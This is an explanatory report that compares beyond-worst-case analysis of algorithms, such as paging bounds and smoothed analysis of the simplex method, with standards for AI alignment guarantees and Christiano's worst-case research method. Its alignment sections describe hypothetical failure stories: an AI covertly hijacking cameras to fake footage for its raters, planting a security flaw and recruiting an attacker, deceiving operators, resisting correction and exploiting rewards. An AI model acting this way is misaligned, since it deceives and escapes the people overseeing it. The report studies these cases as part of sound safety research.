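# Beyond worst-case analysis of algorithms as a model for alignment standards

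## What do worst-case and average-case guarantees promise, and what lies between them?

The analysis of algorithms is the branch of computer science that proves how long a procedure takes, how much memory it needs, and how close its answers come to the best possible ones. Most of its results are worst-case guarantees, which hold on every input. Others are average-case guarantees, which hold for a typical input from some probability distribution. Researchers in "beyond worst-case analysis" look for standards between the two, because many useful algorithms perform terribly only on inputs that their users rarely encounter.

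AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that reliably act as their developers intend. Alignment researchers also want guarantees, and they face a similar difficulty. Good behaviour on every conceivable input may be impossible to achieve or to prove, while a system that behaves well on average in tests can still cause a rare disaster. The intermediate standards of algorithm theory might offer an alternative. Computer scientists developed them to analyse things like running times and memory caches, and the comparison with alignment is this report's own.

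### Two ways to sum up an algorithm

Let A be an algorithm and x an instance, meaning a specific input such as a list to sort. Let cost(A, x) be the measure of interest, such as running time, size of the error, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. When two algorithms are compared, each usually has a lower cost on some instances. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, uses sorting as an example. Insertion sort needs time proportional to n on a list of n items already in order, but up to n² on other lists. Merge sort needs time proportional to n log n on both. To call one of them better overall, an analyst has to summarize each algorithm's costs across instances as a single number.

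The worst-case number is the maximum over all instances of a given size:

$$\max_{x}\ \mathrm{cost}(A,x)$$

The average-case number is the expectation over a stated distribution D:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\mathrm{cost}(A,x)]$$

A worst-case bound holds for every input, so if the bound is good, users don't have to think about which inputs will turn up, whether they run a hospital or a search engine. But the bound doesn't show how often an algorithm comes close to its worst case, and some algorithms almost never do. The simplex method, a standard tool for optimisation under linear constraints, takes exponential time in the worst case but routinely solves problems with millions of variables. Roughgarden describes the picture of data implicit in worst-case analysis as "Murphy's Law", in which the guarantee must hold even against an adversary, an imagined opponent who examines the algorithm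 and then picks the input on which it performs worst. Roughgarden finds this picture paranoid "outside of security applications", and that exception matters for AI.

An average-case bound is often much smaller than a worst-case bound, and it describes what a user will experience over many draws from D. According to Roughgarden's lecture slides, *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, an average is a sensible summary when the analyst has a detailed and stable understanding of the distribution and nobody needs a general-purpose solution. When these conditions fail, designers tend to produce algorithms that work well on the assumed distribution and little else, a problem that Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, compares to overfitting. For example, the simplest form of QuickSort is fast on randomly ordered lists but takes quadratic time on lists that are already sorted, which are not unusual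 inputs. Even with the right D, an average can hide a lot. If the loss is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, an expected loss of one in a million doesn't show which inputs cause the catastrophe or whether somebody could search for them.

Averages are not always the more realistic measure. Sleator and Tarjan (1985) studied rules for rearranging a list that a program searches from the front. In average-case analysis, the better rule was to move each requested item one place forward, but in experiments it was to move the item all the way to the front. Sleator and Tarjan supported the experimental result by proving that, on every sequence of requests, move-to-front takes at most four times as much work as any other rule, even one that knows the whole sequence in advance.

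### Paging, where both summaries fail

Sleator and Tarjan also analysed paging, the problem of deciding which blocks of data, called pages, to keep in a small fast memory, called a cache. The cache holds k pages, and the rest stay in a large slow memory. A request for a page that is not in the cache causes a page fault. The system must then fetch the page and, if the cache is full, evict another without knowing future requests. The natural measure of performance is the fault rate, the share of requests that cause a fault.

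Least recently used (LRU) evicts the page that has gone longest without a request. First-in first-out (FIFO) evicts the page that entered the cache earliest, even if the program used it recently. A third policy, flush-when-full, empties the entire cache whenever it needs room. In practice LRU usually beats FIFO. Flush-when-full is worse than LRU because it never has fewer faults and has more on most sequences.

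None of this shows up in the worst case. Suppose there are k + 1 pages and the cache holds k. A full cache is always missing exactly one page, and the adversary requests that page every time. Every deterministic policy therefore has the same worst-case fault rate, 100%.

Sleator and Tarjan's response was to divide by the faults of an ideal policy that knows the whole sequence in advance and evicts the page whose next request is furthest away. The largest value of this quotient over all sequences is the competitive ratio. On the adversary's sequence the ideal policy faults at most once in k requests, so no deterministic policy can have a ratio below k. LRU achieves k. So does FIFO and, as Roughgarden (2014), in *Online Paging and Resource Augmentation*, points out, so does flush-when-full. With 100 pages the ratio is 100, whereas on real request sequences the ratios for LRU and FIFO are typically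 no larger than 4, according to Albers, Favrholdt and Giel (2005), in *On paging with locality of reference*. The theoretical ratio also grows with the cache, as if there were no point in buying a bigger one. (Policies that evict at random can bring it down to the order of log k, but most of them bear little resemblance to what systems actually use.)

Averaging over all request sequences doesn't distinguish paging policies either. If each request is an independent, uniform draw from N pages, a full cache of k pages contains the next page with probability k/N, whichever pages the policy has kept. So all policies that evict a page only when necessary have the same long-run fault rate, 1 − k/N. *Relative Worst-Order Analysis* (2018), a survey of one method for comparing such algorithms, reports the stronger result that, for any m and n, exactly the same number of sequences of length n cause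 m faults under each of these policies.

### Putting locality into the worst case

The policies differ in practice because of locality of reference, the tendency of programs to request the same pages again soon after using them. Albers and colleagues added locality to worst-case analysis without assuming any probabilities. They take a function f and allow the adversary any sequence in which every window of n consecutive requests contains at most f(n) distinct pages. Setting f(n) = n imposes no restriction, and the more slowly f grows, the more locality a sequence must have. The theorem also requires f to flatten out, staying at each new value for at least as many values of n as it stayed at the previous one.

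Let f⁻¹(m) be the length of the shortest window in which m distinct pages can appear. The key quantity, for a cache of at least two pages, is

$$\alpha_f(k)=\frac{k-1}{f^{-1}(k+1)-2}$$

The adversary can force every deterministic policy to have a fault rate of at least α_f(k). LRU never exceeds this rate, apart from a term that vanishes on long sequences, so it is optimal for each f and each k separately.

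If a cache holds 100 pages and f(n) is the square root of n, rounded up, a window of 10,000 requests contains at most 100 distinct pages. The shortest window that can contain 101 has 10,001 requests. The bound on the fault rate is therefore 99/9,999, or 1/101, which is about 0.99%. Without the restriction on windows, it was 100%. For a cache of k pages, this f gives a bound of 1/(k + 1). Roughgarden's introductory chapter gives a slower decline, proportional to 1/√k, which does not follow from the formula. *Parameterized Analysis of Online Paging* (Roughgarden, 2017) correctly gives about 1/k.

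The proof for LRU cuts the sequence into blocks with k − 1 faults each. A block, together with the single requests just before and after it, forms a stretch that must contain at least k + 1 distinct pages. LRU evicts a page only after k other pages have been requested since its last use, so if any page faults twice in the stretch, or if the page requested just before the block faults later in the stretch, the stretch contains k + 1 distinct pages. Otherwise, the k faults fall on k different pages, and the page requested just before the block is one more. The stretch therefore has length at least f⁻¹(k + 1) and the block at least f⁻¹(k + 1) − 2. Dividing the block's k − 1 faults by this minimum length gives the formula. The argument fails for FIFO because requesting a page already in the cache does not postpone its eviction.

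Roughgarden's lecture notes give an example in which this raises FIFO's fault rate. The cache holds four pages, and the program requests pages 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, 0 over and over. For an f that permits this sequence, the LRU bound is 60%. FIFO keeps evicting page 0, which is every second request, and faults on five requests out of eight, or 62.5%. LRU keeps page 0 in the cache and faults on four out of eight.

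The gap between FIFO and LRU is small here. Albers and colleagues' upper bound for FIFO is k/(f⁻¹(k + 1) − 1), which comes to exactly 1% in the 100-page example, against 0.99% for LRU. Their measurements also show only a slight difference between the two policies. Albers later found a much larger gap. On some families of inputs with high locality, LRU's competitive ratio stays constant while the guarantees for FIFO and flush-when-full tend to k.

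It is easy to investigate whether real programs satisfy such an assumption, because a single scan of a long request sequence yields a usable f. Albers and colleagues did this for 22 recorded traces from two kinds of processor and found few distinct pages even in very large windows. They then compared bounds with measured fault rates. For two of the traces they show in detail, the bound was usually too high by a factor of between k/50 and k/30, or roughly two to three for a cache of 100 pages. For the competitive ratio, the factor is about k/4, or 25 for the same cache.

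A weaker assumption limits the average number of distinct pages per window instead of the maximum. LRU and FIFO then have identical bounds, and the bounds fit the measurements less well. This is because the weaker assumption allows sequences that the limit on the maximum excludes, which cause many faults but seldom occur in practice. So a description of the data has to be plausible and also exclude the cases that weaken the bound.

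### Changing the yardstick

Comparing LRU with an ideal policy that has a smaller cache improves the paging guarantee without any assumption about the data. Sleator and Tarjan showed that LRU with k pages has at most k/(k − h + 1) times as many faults as the ideal policy with h pages, apart from a small additive term. For k = 100, that factor falls from 100 with equal caches to 100/51, just under 2, when h = 50.

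Roughgarden's *Resource Augmentation*, named for this kind of comparison, proves the bound by dividing the request sequence into blocks with k distinct pages each. LRU faults at most k times in a block. After the ideal policy serves a block's first request, its cache has room for only h − 1 other pages. The requests that follow, through the first request of the next block, include k other distinct pages, so the ideal policy must fault at least k − h + 1 times. An engineer can use the result to choose a cache size by working out what size would suffice if eviction decisions were perfect, then doubling it. The same bound holds for FIFO, so it doesn't help in choosing between FIFO and LRU.

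Whether a result like this counts as a success depends on the purpose of the analysis. Roughgarden's 2014 lecture notes distinguish three purposes: explaining or predicting how an algorithm performs in use, comparing algorithms, and designing new ones, since a clear measure of quality gives researchers something to improve on. For paging, the competitive ratio is useless for prediction and mediocre for comparison, because it ranks LRU and flush-when-full as equal. Resource augmentation helps only with prediction, while the locality theorem helps with both prediction and comparison. For design, Roughgarden credits worst-case analysis with thousands of new algorithms, many of them practical, which is a good reason to keep using it.

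### Who chooses what, and when

Many of the intermediate standards fit a formula that Roughgarden's slides place halfway between the first two:

$$\max_{D\in\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\mathrm{cost}(A,x)]$$

The adversary picks a distribution D from a permitted set 𝒟, and an instance is then drawn at random from D. If 𝒟 has only one member, this is the average case. If 𝒟 includes, for every instance, a distribution that always produces that instance, this is the worst case. The guarantee therefore depends on how large 𝒟 is. In the table below, the designer chooses an algorithm before the adversary picks D, except in the last row, where the designer knows D before choosing.

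| Standard | First move | Second move | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Adversary picks any instance | None | Cost |
| Parameterised analysis | Adversary picks an instance with a given degree of difficulty, such as locality f | None | Cost, as a function of the difficulty |
| Stability | Adversary picks an instance whose correct answer survives small changes | None | Cost or error on such instances |
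| Resource augmentation | Adversary picks any instance | An ideal rival with fewer resources solves it | Cost relative to the rival |
| Instance optimality | Adversary picks any instance | The best rival in a stated class solves it | Cost relative to the rival |
| Semi-random model | Chance draws a starting instance | Adversary alters it within set rules | Cost, with high probability |
| Smoothed analysis | Adversary picks any instance | Chance adds slight noise | Expected cost |
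| Unknown distribution | Adversary picks D from a permitted set | Chance draws the instance from D | Expected cost |
| Average case | Analyst fixes D | Chance draws the instance | Expected cost |

It matters whether the adversary or the randomness comes last. In smoothed analysis, noise is added after the adversary has chosen an instance, so it can disrupt a carefully built one. In many semi-random models the adversary acts last and can remove accidental regularities that an algorithm relies on. A method for finding planted cliques, which are hidden groups of mutually connected points in a random network, can fail for this reason. Resource augmentation and instance optimality let the adversary choose any instance, but they limit its power by comparing the algorithm with a rival. An instance does damage only if it is hard for the algorithm and easy for the rival.

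### Learning from examples

The row for unknown distributions includes a standard that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984 and that underlies much of machine learning theory. A learner receives examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, each with the correct yes-or-no label. It must output a rule that, with high probability, makes few mistakes on further draws from D. Roughgarden notes that a single learning algorithm has to work for all distributions.

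For a finite collection of H candidate rules, one of them correct, the argument is short. Take a rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of D. It agrees with the labels of m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). The chance that any such bad rule survives is then at most H·e^(−εm). To push this below δ, it is enough to have

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln H+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

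With a million candidate rules and 1% for both ε and δ, 1,843 examples suffice. Nothing in the calculation depends on D.

Infinite collections need a different measure of richness, the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Rules of the form "yes above some threshold" have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives yes to the lower of two points and no to the higher. Rules of the form "yes inside some interval" have VC dimension 2, because they can produce every pattern on any two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. If the dimension is d, the number of examples a learner needs grows roughly like d/ε, again for every D. If the dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for all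 distributions.

The guarantee holds whichever D the adversary chooses, but only if the examples the learner learns from and the cases it is later given both come from that D.

### An alignment claim written out

A claim about an AI system has more moving parts than a claim about paging. There is the model M that training produced, and there is the input x. There is also the world w, meaning the facts outside the input that decide whether an output does harm, such as whether the person asking for a password reset really owns the account. Write loss(M, x, w) for the harm. The most demanding claim is

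$$\text{for every } M\in\mathcal{M},\ w\in\mathcal{W},\ x\in\mathcal{X}:\quad \mathrm{loss}(M,x,w)\le\varepsilon$$

where ℳ might contain all the models that a training method could produce, 𝒲 all the worlds they could end up in, and 𝒳 all the inputs they could receive. An ordinary safety test supports something far more modest. It concerns one model, in one test environment, on average over one distribution of prompts. Suppose a model gets through 10,000 independent prompts without a failure. With 95% confidence its failure rate is then below about 0.03%. At a million requests a day that still allows some 300 failures daily, and even this figure presupposes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did.

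Between these two claims lies the counterpart of the formula for unknown distributions:

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal{M},\ w\in\mathcal{W}}\ \max_{D\in\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\mathrm{loss}(M,x,w)]\le\varepsilon$$

A claim written this way can be strict about one thing and lenient about another. It might cover every model the training method could produce but only a narrow range of inputs, or a single model in a wide range of worlds. "The system is safe in the worst case" means little until someone specifies the three sets.

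The order of the quantifiers also matters. If the guarantee is that each model has some monitor that catches its failures, engineers can study the model before they build the monitor. A guarantee that a single monitor catches the failures of every model rules this out and is much harder to establish. Similarly, in paging, each request sequence has a perfect policy, but no single policy is perfect for all sequences.

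Of Roughgarden's three purposes, prediction matters most for an alignment guarantee, but an upper bound is enough. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system wants a reliable upper bound on harm. Little is lost if the true figure is a third of the bound, as can happen with the LRU bounds, but a bound of 100% is useless even though it is correct. Comparison is less useful here than in paging, because an operating system has to use some eviction policy, while a developer can decline to deploy even the best-ranked model.

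The case against worst-case analysis is also weaker for AI than for caches. A program's page requests don't depend on the eviction policy, but attackers study the models they attack, and a capable model might behave differently when it recognises a test. In this respect, alignment resembles the security applications that Roughgarden set apart. A worst-case standard can also guide design long before anyone has proved a theorem. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses one in roughly this way, testing each proposed training method against any plausible story of how it could fail.

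## What does "plausible" exclude in worst-case alignment research?

Christiano described his method in his 2021 essay *My research methodology*. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its operators and resists their attempts to correct it. Most proposals for preventing this depend on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet, such as what they learn and how they change as they get larger. Christiano wants a training algorithm that works however those facts turn out. It must also be competitive, meaning it isn't much more expensive than training a similar system without the safeguards.

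He proposes an algorithm, then looks for a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or is uncompetitive. A single such story rules the algorithm out, and he revises it. If he can't find one, he fills in more details of the algorithm, because a concrete proposal is easier to attack. If he still can't find one, the algorithm is ready to build. He would also count a general account of why every algorithm fails as a success. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no known failure story at 25–50%.

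This is a high bar, but it has practical advantages. Thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is often quicker than working out how a network will behave in practice. The failure stories can also be very simple, since an algorithm that works in every plausible case must work in the simple ones.

A commenter on the essay compared the method to counterexample-guided synthesis, a technique for generating computer programs automatically. Written in that form, the goal is to show that

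$$\exists A\ \ \forall s\in S:\quad A \text{ is safe in } s$$

where A is a training algorithm and S is the plausible set, here a set of stories about how the world and the AI might turn out. The technique keeps a list of counterexamples. It finds an A that copes with everything on the list, searches for an s that defeats A, adds that s to the list and starts again. In program synthesis, a solver can often prove that no further s exists. Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety. At best, he expects some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a story.

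### Which stories count

Christiano's method is weaker than a true worst-case analysis, which would include worlds where a laptop can simulate the whole planet atom by atom. He excludes failure stories that contradict themselves or known facts, depend on the AI being too weak to be useful, or violate an assumption he has decided to rely on. He doesn't exclude stories for being strange or improbable.

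Christiano's first example in *My research methodology* is an AI trained on human feedback. The AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out plans that lead to highly rated videos. In the failure story, it finds a plan that covertly gains control of the cameras and stages footage that looks better than any real outcome. Christiano thought this was likely to happen eventually, though perhaps not for a long time, but his method doesn't require estimating how likely it is. He ruled the algorithm out because the story contradicted nothing he knew about the world.

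He tests a story by making it more concrete. For example, the AI might plant a security flaw in some configuration files and send an innocuous-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. If the details contradict each other, he may have to discard the story.

### A story refuted and repaired

One remedy for the camera problem is to train AI assistants that help people evaluate plans. Christiano objects that an AI may learn about the world from so much video that nobody can divide the learning into pieces for assistants to handle. The AI would then know things that its overseers could not find out.

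Imitative generalization is meant to fix this. It searches for a description of the world that looks plausible to a person and that the person can use, perhaps with AI assistance, to predict the data. Ordinary training instead searches for a network that predicts the data, through networks that nobody understands. Someone who can predict a video from such a description might also be able to tell whether the camera has been hacked.

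In Christiano's failure story, the description is about atoms. It predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms that people are made of, and there is an easy way to read the video data directly off the simulated computer that stores it. The description therefore predicts the data without any translation between atoms and the things people care about. Christiano explains in words why the search would leave the translation out, and the argument is easy to write as a formula. Give each description z the score

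$$\mathrm{score}(z)=\log p(z)+\log P(\text{data}\mid z)$$

where p(z) is the plausibility of z before anyone looks at the data, and the second term measures how well a person using z predicts the data. Let h be the missing translation. Adding h to z doesn't improve the predictions, so the second term stays the same. The first term falls, because a longer description makes more claims that could be wrong. If each extra bit of description halves p(z), a 1,000-bit translation makes the description 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less plausible and gains nothing in return.

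Christiano found this story inconsistent. The computer running the simulation is part of the world being simulated, and no computer can run a detailed physical simulation of a region that includes itself. But the contradiction came from simulating the world at the level of atoms, which the story doesn't require. An AI has to reason about much of the world in approximate terms, and those terms could still be lower-level than human ones, or alien. The search could then leave out the translation for the same reason as before. Christiano concluded that the repaired story could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

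Another commenter asked why people wouldn't notice that they couldn't predict the things they cared about, and have the AI search again. They might well notice, but a second search with the same score would favour the same kind of description, so the algorithm would need a new rule for choosing a description.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give a later version of the objection in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that needs no physics simulation. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, and represent both human and AI knowledge as Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities). In the worst case, the net that best predicts the video from the vault's camera contains none of the variables people use, such as "diamond" or "robber". It is then unclear how people could use that net to answer questions about anything except the video.

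Many people doubt that such stories are useful, since real networks don't learn anything as tidy as a physics simulation. Christiano replies that he hasn't seen an alignment scheme that works because a network is complicated. If a scheme fails when the AI's reasoning is simple, he doubts that it will succeed when the reasoning is messy. Such a scheme could still succeed, and he would then move on to messier stories.

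### Adding assumptions about the world

If every algorithm looks doomed and he has no new ideas, Christiano goes back over the failure stories in more detail. He may then adopt an assumption that seems to make alignment possible and discard the stories that violate it. The example in *My research methodology* is the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much influence. People whose aligned AI controls half the world's resources could then expect to keep about half the influence. The assumption rules out stories in which people have equally capable aligned AI and lose anyway. Critics reply that unaligned AIs could cause wars, pandemics and food shortages, which harm people more than machines.

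Albers and colleagues did something similar for paging, which Christiano doesn't mention, when they limited the number of distinct pages in each window of requests. In both cases, researchers restricted the adversary because they found that an unrestricted one always wins.

The paging assumption is easier to check and adjust, however. Albers and colleagues could scan recorded request sequences to see how much locality real programs have, whereas no existing record can show which strategies future AIs will find. Their bound also depends on the locality function f, so anyone who doubts one choice of f can substitute a more cautious one and see how much weaker the bound becomes. We can't tell from the strategy-stealing assumption, as stated, what happens if it is slightly wrong. Christiano would like his assumptions to be more like f. He writes that he'd be thrilled if an alignment scheme came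 to depend on clearly defined quantities that researchers could measure as models grow.

Assuming that a failure is very unlikely would bring a method closer to an average-case guarantee, because the assumption is a claim about probability. One commenter, who thought alignment researchers were too reluctant to add assumptions, described an AI with built-in safety interlocks. The AI could do harm if its predictive model wrongly showed that disabling the interlocks would leave its hardware untouched and increase production. The commenter proposed assuming that the risk of this error is very low. Anyone could make the same assumption about the camera story.

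### How high to set the bar

A further comment on *My research methodology* arranged the possible standards as a ladder.

| Standard | When the researcher is satisfied |
|---|---|
| Naive | There is a story about how the scheme works |
| Typical-case | After a hard search for failures, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case | After a hard search, the researcher can't think of any plausible failure |
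| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, the researcher can't think of any logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | As with ordinary paranoia, and there is also a written argument that the scheme won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

The commenter identified Christiano's method with the worst-case standard and asked what "plausible" meant. The method becomes ordinary paranoia if almost anything is plausible, and typical-case analysis if very little is. Christiano replied that he didn't see much difference between the worst-case standard and ordinary paranoia. He wrote that plausibility is a spectrum and doesn't need a firm line. As the work proceeds, the most plausible remaining failure should become less and less plausible, until it is obviously absurd. He saw security mindset as a more distant stopping point. After searching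 long enough without finding a story of failure, researchers can try to argue that none exists.

Later in 2021, Christiano and colleagues used wording close to the commenter's definition of ordinary paranoia. They describe their research as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a test case that defeats it. The builder can object that the case is implausible, or ask for details that might expose a contradiction. In one test case, the AI makes all its predictions with a Bayes net. Real networks are messier, but the strategy still has to work in this case, however unlikely, because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. The rules are more lenient about what counts as a failure, since the breaker must argue that the AI understood a question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew that the answer was wrong.

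### Hard graphs and early cryptography

For a theorist of algorithms, the worst case might be a particular graph (a network of points connected by edges) on which an algorithm runs slowly. Christiano thinks such cases resemble his failure stories because both start out vague. A theorist might ask what happens if a graph consists of two dense clusters with only two edges between them. The theorist could then list every point and edge, but nobody can list every fact about the world in a failure story. Christiano concedes that theorists therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, and he thinks this difference will make it much harder to get traditional theorists on board. But he considers it mostly a difference of degree, since theorists rarely need to write out the whole graph.

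That seems to overrate the stories. Theorists can leave a graph vague because they can settle a dispute about it by writing the graph down, running the algorithm and counting the steps. People who disagree about a story of the future have no equivalent procedure.

Christiano's more hopeful comparison is with cryptography. In its early days, he writes, researchers looked for stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and this led only gradually to definitions such as semantic security. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if seeing an encrypted message lets an efficient eavesdropper learn practically nothing new about its content except its length. The definition covers every efficient eavesdropper, including those with methods nobody has thought of, so researchers no longer have to judge each story separately. Christiano places alignment at the earlier stage. Theoretical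 computer science usually moves past that stage quickly, but he notes that very few people have approached alignment this way.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano wasn't sure. He expected that, for almost any practical system with a security proof, he could quickly describe attacks that the proof didn't rule out. For example, an attacker who times the encryption may learn things that the definition doesn't cover. So formal definitions also exclude some attacks, but because the definitions are written down, a critic can see which ones are missing.

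### Disagreeing about a refutation

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough. Christiano answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", which puts the burden of proof on whoever defends the algorithm. Shah then offered a story that would refute every proposed algorithm if it counted as plausible. In this story, the designers overlook some circumstance, the AI learns a rule that works in every circumstance they considered, and the overlooked circumstance occurs.

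Christiano replied that he starts from stories like this but then wants to know why the rule leads to catastrophe there. He asks for more detail a limited number of times, since nobody can specify billions of parameters one by one, and accepts the story if no contradiction has appeared by then. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah doubted he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions, but did not present this as a judgment of the method. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* likewise finds that Christiano's essay and the later report don't describe the steps of the basic research loop in enough detail.

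Two competent researchers can therefore agree on every detail of an algorithm and a story, and still disagree about whether the algorithm has failed. For example, many alignment schemes use helper models to train or check more powerful ones. A commenter called Ofer described a story in which every model capable enough to help is also capable enough to be dangerously misaligned without anyone noticing in time. All competitive schemes of this kind fail if that story is plausible, but it refutes none of them if it isn't.

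How much this matters depends on why someone is assuming the worst. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often conflate several distinct reasons for doing so. Christiano and colleagues give at least two. They fear that methods which work on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards with little warning, and they find simple extreme cases quicker to study. If the aim is quick study, a loose standard of plausibility does fairly little harm, because a far-fetched story wastes some research time and perhaps leads researchers to reject a usable algorithm. When a developer is deciding whether to deploy a system, the dangerous mistake is to exclude a story that then comes true.

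Experiments can settle some of these disputes. In 2021 Christiano didn't know if or when an AI would exploit its reward as the camera story describes. By late 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reported that training in environments used for production models had led to egregious misalignment when the models exploited flaws in their rewards. Nobody can now dismiss that whole family of stories as implausible. Using experiments to rule out a story is harder, because a failure that today's models don't show may still appear in more capable ones.

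## How does smoothed analysis work?

Christiano lets researchers judge which cases are too implausible to count. Smoothed analysis replaces that judgement with a calculation, in which a bad case matters little if adding slight random noise to it would make it no longer bad. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented it to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite being exponentially slow in the worst case.

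The simplex method solves linear programs, which are problems of maximising a linear quantity, such as a factory's profit, within linear limits, such as the available hours of labour. The choices that satisfy every limit form a solid with flat faces, and if there is a best choice, it can be found at a corner. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one. A pivot rule determines which edge to take when several lead to better corners. Bach and Huiberts (2025) report in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that the number of moves in practice grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the problem.

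In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built linear programs that take far longer. Their solid is a slightly squashed cube in d dimensions:

$$\text{maximise } x_d \ \text{ subject to }\ 0\le x_1\le 1,\quad \varepsilon x_{j-1}\le x_j\le 1-\varepsilon x_{j-1}\ \text{ for } j=2,\dots,d$$

where ε is between 0 and 1/2. With ε = 1/4 and three dimensions, the eight corners have heights 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. Bland's rule goes through the variables in a fixed order and takes the first move that improves the objective. Starting from the bottom, it visits all eight corners in order of height, although a single edge leads from the bottom corner to the top one. In d dimensions it makes 2^d − 1 moves. For 50 variables, at a million moves per second, that takes more than 35 years.

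### Noise after the adversary's choice

In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers proved that versions of the simplex method are fast on average over random linear programs. But real linear programs have a structure that random ones lack. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, therefore let the adversary choose the program and added the randomness afterwards. They define the smoothed cost of an algorithm A as

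$$\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\mathrm{cost}(A,\;x+\sigma\lVert x\rVert\, g)\big]$$

where x is the adversary's input, ‖x‖ measures how large its numbers are, and g is a list of independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise has to scale with ‖x‖, because otherwise the adversary could make it negligible by multiplying every number by a billion. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if this quantity is at most a polynomial in the input size and 1/σ.

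As σ approaches zero, the algorithm receives almost exactly what the adversary chose, and smoothed analysis becomes worst-case analysis. When σ is very large, the noise dominates the adversary's numbers, and it becomes average-case analysis. For a linear program with 100 variables, scaled so that each constraint has length at most 1, Bach and Huiberts' rule of thumb implies that a constraint contains more noise than structure once σ exceeds 0.1, and the interesting values of σ are much smaller than that.

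Suppose an algorithm takes a number between 0 and 1 as input. It runs for one step on most inputs but for a million steps on inputs in a bad interval one billionth long. An adversary picks an input, and noise then moves it to a random point in a surrounding interval of length 1/1,000. The chance of landing in the bad interval is at most one in a million, so the expected running time is at most about two steps. If the bad interval were 1/100 long, the adversary could pick its middle, and the noisy input would never leave it. The smoothed running time would then be a million steps, while the average over all inputs would be only about 10,000.

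Spielman and Teng explain the name with a similar picture in a later survey, also titled *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. If we plot running time against input and blur the plot slightly, narrow spikes disappear but broad plateaus stay, and the smoothed complexity is the highest peak that remains.

### The simplex theorem and its successors

Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity when noise is added to every number in the constraints. They used the shadow vertex rule, which projects the solid onto a plane and follows the edge of the resulting polygon, called the shadow. The method makes at most as many moves as the shadow has corners. A shadow of moderate size can have exponentially many corners only if most of them are crowded together or almost flat, and noise makes this unlikely.

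Their first bound was very large, and later authors lowered it. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang had the best dependence on the noise level σ until Bach and Huiberts improved it. The table leaves out constant factors and terms that don't depend on σ.

| Result | Expected number of moves, with d variables and n constraints | Growth of the bound if σ shrinks 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | σ⁻³⁰ d⁵⁵ n⁸⁶ | 10⁶⁰ |
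| Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2023 | σ^(−3/2) d^(13/4) (log n)^(7/4) | 1,000 |
| Bach and Huiberts | σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) | 10 |

With 10 variables, 20 constraints and σ = 0.01, the first formula gives more than 10²²⁶ moves. Each corner of the solid is where 10 of the 20 constraints meet, so there are at most 184,756 corners, and the bound is useless for this problem. Spielman and Teng admitted their polynomial was large and said they hadn't tried to optimise it. Bach and Huiberts' formula gives about 38,000 moves.

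Bach and Huiberts improved the bound by letting the algorithm choose its plane partly at random. In earlier proofs, the noise in the data also had to prevent the plane from lining up badly with the solid, which made the bounds worse. They also proved a lower bound that grows like σ^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, and holds for every pivot rule, so no simplex method can have a better dependence on noise in general. The lower bound concerns programs with about (4/σ)^d constraints, or about 10²⁶ for 10 variables and σ = 0.01, and programs of ordinary size may still be much easier.

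### A proof with knapsacks

The full simplex proof is long, but a result about the knapsack problem shows how such proofs work. Each of n items has a profit and a weight, and the task is to choose the most profitable set of items within a weight limit. One set dominates another if it has at least as much profit and no more weight, and is strictly better in at least one of the two. At least one optimal set is undominated. The Nemhauser-Ullmann algorithm considers the items one at a time and keeps a list of the undominated sets so far, so it is fast if the lists stay short.

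In the worst case, all 2^n sets of n items are undominated. This happens, for example, when item i has profit 2^i and weight 2^i, because a heavier set is then always more profitable. With 20 items, there are 1,048,576 undominated sets.

Röglin (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization*, gives a short proof that noise prevents this, based on work by Beier, Röglin and Vöcking. The adversary chooses the profits exactly. For each weight, it can choose only an interval of length 1/φ between 0 and 1, and chance then draws the weight uniformly from that interval. With φ = 1 this is an average case, and as φ grows it approaches the worst case. The theorem is

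$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of undominated sets}]\ \le\ n^2\varphi+1$$

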